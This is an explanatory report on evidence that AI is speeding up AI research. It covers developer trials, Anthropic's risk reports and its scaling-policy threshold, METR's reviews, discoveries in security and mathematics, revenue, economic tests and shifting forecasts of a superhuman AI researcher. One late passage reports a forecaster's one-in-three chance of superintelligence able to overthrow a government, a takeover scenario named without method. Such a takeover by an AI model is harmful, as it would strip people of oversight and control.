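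METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presented data from a second trial. Developers from the first trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took about 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. The trial probably understated the benefit because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some also withheld the tasks they expected it to help with most, so the trial couldn't measure its effect on that work.

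Developers in the first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Applying that correction to the Slack polls would reduce 12 to 8, but the trial doesn't justify doing so because the tools, tasks and people were all different. The error could be much larger when someone has to imagine doing a month of work without tools they now use all day.

METR (2026) reported on a survey of AI use in May and named inaccurate answers to complex quantitative questions as the most severe problem with surveys. The survey had separate questions about speed and the value of the work, which can differ widely. A researcher who runs ten experiments in the time one used to take is ten times as fast, but if the other nine test ideas that were too unpromising to try before, the value of the work has risen by much less.

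Cotra thinks the 12-fold figure may still be about right. She starts from a doubling of overall progress and works back to estimate that algorithms are improving perhaps two to three times as fast. She gives labour and computing for experiments equal weight, so the speed-up in labour is the square of that number, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because the easiest improvements have already been made. She compares the result to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which would have a much stronger effect than giving each of them nine colleagues.

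Her calculation shows that a large productivity gain is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. But it gives the polls little independent support, because its result depends heavily on labour's assumed share of research input. It also assumes the doubling, so it can't confirm that the doubling happened.

Code output is another possible measure. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR considered what this implies for researchers and concluded that, in every economic model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa 2026).

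If code and other work combine in fixed shares, and code counts for half of a researcher's output, then eight times as much code multiplies the output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If code counts for a third, the output doubles. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI-written code is longer or less useful, the result would be lower. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His estimate is still more useful than a poll because it starts from what people produced.

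### Anthropic's own estimates and threshold

Anthropic's published estimate of the speed-up rose through the autumn, from at least 1.5 in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5, according to thezvi. A system card is the document in which a company describes a model's tests and risks.

In its August risk report, the company had said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but it did not show how close the estimate was to the limit.

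In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had criticised the previous risk report, from February, more sharply. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that a staff survey the report relied on provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

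The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, uses it to define a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Under the July 2026 version, as summarised by Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI doing AI research, rather than to more computing or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic said in its US filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

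Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The policy's wording supports her, because it requires only that a doubling be expected and that the link to AI be plausible. But METR's central estimate is exactly at the threshold, and its range of 1.3 to 3 extends well below and above it. The answer also depends on the baseline. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow between March 2024 and October 2025, doubling that pace might still fall short of twice the fastest sustained rate. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

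Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research is done by AI, using its R&D Automation Index. By this measure, Claude led under 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the level is uncertain, but rating error alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

The index doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the work that people lead, and that help may matter more at present. The timing supports METR's view of how the acceleration began. In February, four months after the AECI slope changed, Claude was still leading almost none of the research, so AI-led projects cannot have caused the change.

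### OpenAI's measures

OpenAI has mostly described its progress in terms of milestones. In September it said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is to build, by March 2028, a model that can advance deep learning and alignment research, and The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards it.

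An intern of this kind could save researchers a lot of time without changing the overall pace much. Naam reads slow growth from OpenAI's chart of research tasks, and that growth fits the steady gain of 15 or 16 points a year in the company's public scores better than a doubling.

OpenAI's agents may be less useful for research than Anthropic's, or any speed-up may not have reached OpenAI's public models yet. METR needed scores from Anthropic's unreleased models to tell a single jump from a faster rate of improvement, and scores from OpenAI's released models aren't enough to make the same distinction.

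## Does the speed-up show outside the laboratories' tests?

In the first half of 2026, people reported software vulnerabilities much faster than in 2025, and the leading AI companies' revenue also grew faster. US productivity growth did not change. In October and November, AI produced a series of mathematical results that would have seemed out of reach a year earlier, though outsiders have thoroughly checked only a few of them.

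Forecasters look for evidence outside the laboratories' tests because developers train models on the kinds of task that the main scales contain. It is harder to train a model to win paying customers or prove a new theorem.

Measures from outside the laboratories also reflect things other than AI progress. Revenue depends on prices and on the supply of chips, and the number of vulnerabilities found depends on how hard people look. Economic statistics appear late and average over millions of firms. Steady progress can also produce a sudden burst of sales or discoveries once AI becomes good enough to be useful.

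### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined whether the world was making discoveries faster. For *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), they plotted all the public data series they could find and looked for a change of slope, marking January 2026 as a possible break. They counted discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI, because people may not mention its help. AI agents collected and analysed the data. The two researchers audited the results but warned that mistakes probably remained.

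The clearest acceleration was in security. The last column below shows each 2026 count, scaled up to a full year, divided by the 2025 count.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026, up to | Credited to AI in 2026 | Yearly rate relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | at least 18 | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 | 2.8 times |
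| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 | 2.5 times |

Some of the extra reports were above the lowest severity. In cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, the number of such reports rose from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026. Across the data as a whole, though, serious vulnerabilities increased less than minor ones. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited grew even more slowly. The security company VulnCheck counted 45 percent more new vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more that attackers had exploited. Attackers can start exploiting a vulnerability months or years after it is disclosed, so that gap may partly close.

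More searching could explain much of the rise. Anthropic alone had pledged up to $100 million of access to Mythos Preview for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. A given method can find only a limited number of bugs in a program, so a better method could produce a surge that fades as the backlog clears. Seven months of data isn't enough to tell such a surge from a lasting increase.

In mathematics, METR found a likely acceleration that was hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July, compared with 377 in January, but a count of papers doesn't measure their value. Lists of open problems are a better guide because mathematicians chose the problems in advance. From 2019 to 2025, people solved slightly under two problems a year on Ben Green's list of 100. After the list was revised in December 2025, they settled two more and half of a third.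 AI contributed to one of the two and to the half. Solutions to Paul Erdős's much longer list of problems also increased in 2026, but they had already increased in 2024, which METR could not explain, and many of the solution dates are unreliable.

The third group contained seven series on algorithms, and none showed a clear change of slope. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning problems, became 13 percent faster with its 2024 release and only 0.6 percent faster with the next. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, five contributions credited to AI accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress.

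That contest is the closest of the seven to AI research, so its record matters most for judging a take-off. Cunningham and Rush found the lack of acceleration puzzling, since other researchers had reported that even a simple model could advance the record on several optimisation problems at trivial cost. One possible explanation is secrecy. An AI company has good reason to keep a better training method to itself, even if it has good reason to publish a security bug it finds in someone else's software. Anthropic also restricts how much its public models help with building advanced language models. An acceleration in the work that would drive a take-off might therefore not show up in public data.

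### The mathematical results of October and November

One of the seven flat lines, the record for matrix multiplication, soon dropped sharply. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes roughly n^ω operations when *n* is very large, and mathematicians have tried since 1969 to lower the proven upper bound on ω. The method taught at school has an exponent of 3, so doubling *n* makes the work eight times as large. By 2024 the record was 2.371339, and the six improvements since 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI-written proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as the previous six combined. With the new exponent, doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 5.2 before.

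This result has been checked unusually thoroughly. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, proved it more simply and extended it from complex numbers to every number system that allows division. They also wrote their own version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. They list seven other papers that simplify or extend the original. OpenAI's argument established that fast methods exist without constructing one, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned it into an explicit algorithm. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) showed that the same ingredients cannot lower the bound further.

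A small calculation by Doğan and colleagues suggests that the drop was so large because the whole field had been held up by one missing idea, a rule for adding up the contributions of blocks that partly overlap. They applied the rule to a tensor (a three-dimensional table of numbers) that Volker Strassen described in 1987, and obtained (2n)^(ω/3) ≤ n + 1 for every whole number *n*. With n = 3, this gives ω ≤ 2.322, which already beats the old record. The discovery is remarkable, but we can't infer from it how often AI will find such ideas.

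Most of the other results in OpenAI's October release have had much less scrutiny. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) reports that none had been peer reviewed and that OpenAI's own catalogue of Lean proofs marked their review status as "unchecked". Xie examined 38 of the most prominent groups and initially labelled 19 as having a Lean version of the main claim, but did not run the code.

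The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. A day later, it was certified by the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checking programs on it, two of which have been proved unable to accept an invalid argument.

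A computer check can still mislead if the formal statement differs from the one mathematicians care about. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and the checkers confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology separately confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. His check also covered a more general version of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions.

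The proof is therefore almost certainly correct. But International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human fully understood it. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

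On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that no efficient method exists for computing the permanent of a matrix, a quantity defined almost exactly like the easily computed determinant. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed outside checks with three separate programs. But according to Anthropic's own documentation, quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, no human mathematician has checked it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statements match the paper's claims.

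| Claim | Announced | Outside checking by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem (OpenAI) | September | Many consider it credible, but it has no formal recognition |
| ω is at most 9/4 (OpenAI) | 6 October | Several groups re-proved it, one with its own Lean version |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November | Lean and Mathlib communities certified it |
| Valiant's conjecture (Anthropic) | 23 November | Three programs accepted it; no known human review |
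| Valiant's conjecture (OpenAI) | 23 November | Lean version published; no known outside check |
| ω is exactly 9/4; a faster Fourier transform (OpenAI) | 24 November | Lean versions published; no known outside check |
| Six computer-science and mathematics papers (Google) | Late November | None known |

*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that such results mark the start of the singularity, because AI now produces new knowledge and some of that knowledge helps to build better AI. Bauschard calls the three months between Anthropic's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis in August and the full proof in November the real headline. But the interval is a poor measure of speed, because a proof either works or fails, so steadily improving models can produce nothing usable for years and then a complete proof. Anthropic had also said in August that it did not expect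 the methods behind its partial result to lead to a full proof.

Companies now also put a lot of effort into famous problems. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about how fluids flow. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the company did this after hearing that other researchers were close to a solution. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, said that OpenAI's solution used the same approach that he and Alpöge had been taking.

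The results supersede METR's August finding for the matrix exponent and strengthen its tentative finding for mathematics. They are weaker evidence for the feedback loop. Matrix multiplication is the basic operation of language models, but ω describes how the number of operations grows for extremely large matrices. A method with a lower exponent can be slower at the sizes computers handle in practice, and any benefit to AI training would depend on how well the new methods run on real chips.

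### Revenue and the changing mix of companies

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026. This apparent acceleration could occur even if no individual company's growth sped up.

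OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company's revenue starts at 100 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another's starts at 10 and grows tenfold.

| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of the total | Faster company's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 | – | 9% |
| 1 | 350 | 100 | 450 | 4.1-fold | 22% |
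| 2 | 1,225 | 1,000 | 2,225 | 4.9-fold | 45% |
| 3 | 4,288 | 10,000 | 14,288 | 6.4-fold | 70% |

Neither company's growth rate changes. The total's growth is an average of the two rates, weighted by each company's share at the start of the year, so it rises towards tenfold as the faster company's share grows.

This effect probably explains much of the increase between 2024 and 2025 but not all of the increase in 2026. At these two rates, total revenue can grow eightfold in a year only if the faster company starts the year with about 69 percent of it. Anthropic had only just caught up with OpenAI by the spring, so its own growth must have sped up. Todd's figures confirm that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter, an annualised rate of 81-fold. He doubted that this could last because there were not enough chips to serve so many customers.

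Revenue can grow faster without faster progress in AI. Many programmers began to find coding agents useful at about the same time, so many would have started paying for them then. Some of Anthropic's gain also came from taking market share from competitors, which doesn't add to the industry's total sales.

Todd also watches the price of computing, because companies would bid up chip rents if AI workers became as useful as people. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run roughly ten workers of GPT-5's ability, while a typical American office worker costs about $50 an hour. Rents had usually fallen by about 30 percent a year as chips improved, but they rose by 30 percent in the four months before he wrote. He could not tell whether the rise was temporary. A shortage of new chips would also push rents up.

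### More code, but not many more users

The share of firms using AI has grown far more slowly than AI revenue. In a US Census Bureau survey, it rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to about 22 percent in July 2026, or about half a percentage point a month. These figures come from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

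The two measures are compatible. The survey counts a firm once whether it pays for a single chatbot subscription or runs a thousand agents, so it doesn't measure heavier use by firms that already have AI. If the number of business users rises by a fifth while revenue multiplies, most of the extra money probably comes from existing customers spending more. The gains from AI would then be concentrated in few firms, at least at first.

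Even heavy use of AI may not lead to much more finished work. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

Writing code is only one stage in making software. Someone must also decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade people to use it. If those stages take as long as before, faster coding mostly leaves more code waiting to be reviewed, tested and adopted. Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code may likewise have produced a much smaller increase in useful research. But a laboratory may make better use of extra code than a software firm can, because it can run experiments without finding customers for them.

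### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

A take-off that transformed the world should eventually show in national statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus defined an economic singularity as a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply because improvements in computing and AI cascade through the economy. He built a growth model and used it to devise several tests, which suggested that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of the paper, interprets "not near" as not before 2100.

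In his model, the outcome depends mainly on whether information technology can replace other inputs, including human labour. Suppose every product needs at least one hour of human work. Then the economy can't make more products than there are hours of human work available, however many computers it has. If computers can also do that work, output can grow with the number of computers, some of it can buy more computers, and growth no longer depends on the number of people.

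The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of the six tests in the 2021 version of the paper. The table gives its ratings as of 1 July 2026.

| Nordhaus's test | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Not updated; too hard to measure consistently |
| Productivity growth is rising | No break from recent levels |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Strong evidence |
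| Capital is growing relative to output | Not updated; could move either way in a transformation |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Mild evidence on two measures, strong on a third |
| Productivity growth missing from official statistics is rising | Not updated; lacks regular data |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab added other indicators, such as interest rates and energy use, for a total of 12. It rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence, and found no decisive evidence of a transformation.

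The two strong ratings don't show that anything changed when language models arrived. The lab estimates how much each indicator normally varies, using data up to 2019, and then simulates later values around its 2010 level. A value above 95 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence. An indicator that has risen steadily since long before modern AI can therefore earn that rating by continuing to rise. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing old upward trends. The lab chose this design because it regards the persistence of such a trend as evidence too.

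The neutral ratings could miss a recent speed-up because the lab averages each indicator over a year. A speed-up that began in late 2025 would barely register by July 2026. AI could also speed up research inside a few companies long before it noticeably raised national output. Normal productivity growth is therefore good evidence that an economic singularity had not happened by mid-2026, but weak evidence about whether a take-off had begun.

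### Vinge's symptoms in 2026

The mathematical results fit Vinge's prediction that automation would reach ever higher levels of work. Proving famous conjectures is about the highest level he could have named, and Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". There is less support for Vinge's prediction that a shrinking elite would do the productive work. Capital's rising share of income is consistent with it, but that rise began before language models existed. If such an elite were doing most of the work with AI's help, output per hour should also have risen by now.

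Ideas do seem to spread faster, at least among specialists. Within five weeks of OpenAI's matrix proof, mathematicians had simplified it, extended it and turned it into an algorithm. But Vinge had in mind the spread of ideas into the wider culture, which took about eighteen months in 1993. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, 22 percent of US firms were using AI, which is not obviously faster.

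The symptom most clearly present is talk of the singularity itself, which a run of impressive results could produce without a take-off.

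## Why have forecasters' dates moved back and forth?

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, pushed back its dates for automated AI research. It then brought them forward in April, August and November 2026. The November change was the largest and came five days after METR published its report on Anthropic. Much of the movement comes from changing views on how much AI speeds up research before it can do the research alone.

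The group has used several milestones, which are easy to confuse:

- A superhuman coder, the first milestone in 2025, is AI good enough that a company could use 5 percent of its computing to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each coding 30 times as fast as its best programmer. This definition comes from the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*.
- An Automated Coder, which later replaced it, is a somewhat easier milestone. The company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
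- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The table gives medians, the dates by which each forecaster thought the milestone as likely as not.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
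|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 model | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

The last row is a bigger change than it looks from the dates alone, because an AI that can replace the best researchers must also be able to code. In August, Lifland expected AI to take over coding in 2030, but twelve weeks later he expected it to take over all of AI research in 2027.

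### AI 2027 and the later dates of December 2025

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI learns to do all the coding in an AI company, speeds up its own development and reaches superintelligence within the year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the team, explains that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while they were writing, but they kept 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year. The other members had later medians. The post suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, though many readers took 2027 for the group's central forecast.

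The most likely year and the median can differ when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose someone gives 15 percent to 2026, 25 percent to 2027 and 15 percent to 2028, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2028, when the total first passes 50 percent.

The group replaced its forecasting model that December. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, in significant part because the group now expected less speed-up from AI before that point. A small change in this assumption can move a date by years. If six years of research at human speed remain, the work would take three years with an average speed-up of 2 and five years with an average speed-up of 1.2, even if today's AI models were equally good in both cases.

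*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the new model's dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. It attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips, which the forecasters' own explanation emphasises less. Kokotajlo's personal forecast moved less than the model's. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, he said when announcing the change that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected the milestone "around 2030".

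### Why the dates moved earlier again in April and August

By April 2026, METR had published its new task set and measured several new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

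A simple calculation shows that Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time mattered more than his lower horizon requirement. If the 80 percent horizon starts at 2.4 hours, a fifth of Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon, and a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching three years takes 11.3 doublings, or 62 months at the old doubling time of 5.5 months. His new doubling time of 4 months cuts this by 17 months, and lowering the requirement to one year cuts it by only another six. His actual median is earlier than this calculation gives, partly because the full model lets AI speed up its own development.

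The required time horizon is still the weaker part of the method, because nobody knows what time horizon an AI needs to be an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one is enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other methods in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The other, which they favour most, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

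An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The next table varies his other inputs and keeps the final uplift at 20.

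| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months (staff surveys, adjusted) | November 2027 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey in April) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 (top of the range from METR's second trial) | 5 months | May 2029 |

Anthropic's staff surveys suggested even faster growth, from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which is a doubling every two months. The adjustment to 3.5 allows for Claude Mythos Preview being above Anthropic's trend. But the surveys covered different people. The first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is an average from a later survey. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose judgement he respects, thought uplift was growing more slowly.

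All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him more confident. The agreement is less impressive because the authors had to guess the inputs. They tried not to look at the results before choosing values, but acknowledged that they might still have chosen ones that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had looked at the simplified uplift model's output before setting his values.

The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070. His median was more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, partly because he allowed for unknown errors in the model and for shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, whose median was January 2029, thought that AI's poor judgement and unreliability might become the bottleneck even if its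 technical skill kept improving.

According to the August update, the dates also assume that companies develop AI as fast as the technology allows. A pause in training would delay the milestone without showing that the forecast was wrong.

### From "twice as fast" to 1.7

METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI.

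If AI supplies 80 percent of a doubling in speed, simple addition gives AI alone a factor of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. But speed-ups usually multiply. Splitting the doubling 80/20 on a logarithmic scale gives AI a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and all other causes together a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, which multiply to 2. Adding gives almost the same answer for AI if we start from METR's measured slope of 1.9 instead of 2, because 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

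The 1.7 figure is only a rough estimate. METR's range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3. If AI's share is fixed at 80 percent, which is a guess, the multiplicative method puts the acceleration due to AI between 1.2 and 2.4.

A factor of 1.7 surprised the group. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, which produced the earliest dates, had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The figure is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, but in August the group had estimated that real progress was at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

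Lifland and colleagues checked their model for wrong inputs and structural faults, but their analysis was highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of the main errors they suspected concerns coding by AI that is already close to the Automated Coder level. The December 2025 revision might also be at fault, since it lowered the speed-up expected before full automation, and METR then reported a large one.

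### How the November forecasts work

The group extended several trends and also ran its full model again.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how automated its research tasks are | Late 2027 |
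| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, which assumes a runaway loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model, matched to an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running. The first method doesn't rely on further acceleration. If AI's taste keeps improving at the recent rate, AI becomes a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. The third method has no feedback loop either. The fourth gives two dates because its starting point is uncertain. The date is December if the staff's own estimates of uplift are accurate, and July if AI did almost no useful research a year earlier, which would make the whole speed-up recent.

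The full model simulates many futures, each with different values for uncertain quantities such as the difficulty of the last coding tasks. The group kept only the futures in which AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In half of these, a superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. In the typical one, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, and further automation speeds up the remaining work.

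The group then also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the dates later because it implies slower growth than most of the surviving futures had. Even that slower growth is fast, since an increase from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means AI's added speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months.

Filtering is a reasonable way to update a model, but it can select only from futures the model can produce. In 10,000 runs of Kokotajlo's August version, fewer than 400 would have reached 1.7. If Anthropic sped up for a reason the model leaves out, those few runs match the measurement by accident and are a poor guide to 2027. The simple trends avoid this problem, and most give later dates.

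All the authors concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless development was deliberately and substantially slowed. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that a top-expert-dominating AI would also arrive before 2028.

### Other forecasters in November

Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, gave three public lectures in November. He argues that AI is starting to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics, so abilities will probably improve much faster within a year or two (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, there would be superintelligence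 powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. That is a high probability for such an event, but it still means the event was twice as likely not to happen in that time. The interview also discussed a fact that is awkward for his view, which is that revenue growth was slowing although METR had found progress twice as fast.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his emphasis more than his reasoning. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was "moderately bearish" about the near future but "explosively bullish" about the long term. He argued that AI companies were paying experts to build practice environments for web browsers and spreadsheets, which would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. He also found it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to give AI that ability. By November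 2026, he was predicting that AI would at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

Zvi Mowshowitz thought the revisions went in the right direction but slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed development down. He made only minor changes after METR's report because he already believed what the companies were saying about their own pace, and he thought others should have revised their dates months earlier.

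Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, had pushed his dates back after GPT-5. According to thezvi, he had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. The August update also quotes his private estimate of a 1.7-fold gain in researchers' productivity, but if labour makes up a third of research input, that gain raises the total only 1.2-fold. Greenblatt had also discussed a possible backlog of unused pretraining improvements, which could push progress above its trend in 2026 without any feedback loop.

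Larger groups of forecasters gave much later dates, but they answered before METR's report. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a survey from April and May. The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Both medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That definition is no more demanding than a top-expert-dominating AI, so definitions can't explain a gap of two decades. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the medians in late July 2026 were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

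In an earlier survey, METR (2025) and the institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027, and to estimate the chance that progress would then become more than three times as fast. Anthropic's apparent doubling is a smaller increase, but it came before AI had matched top researchers.

### The sceptics who did not move

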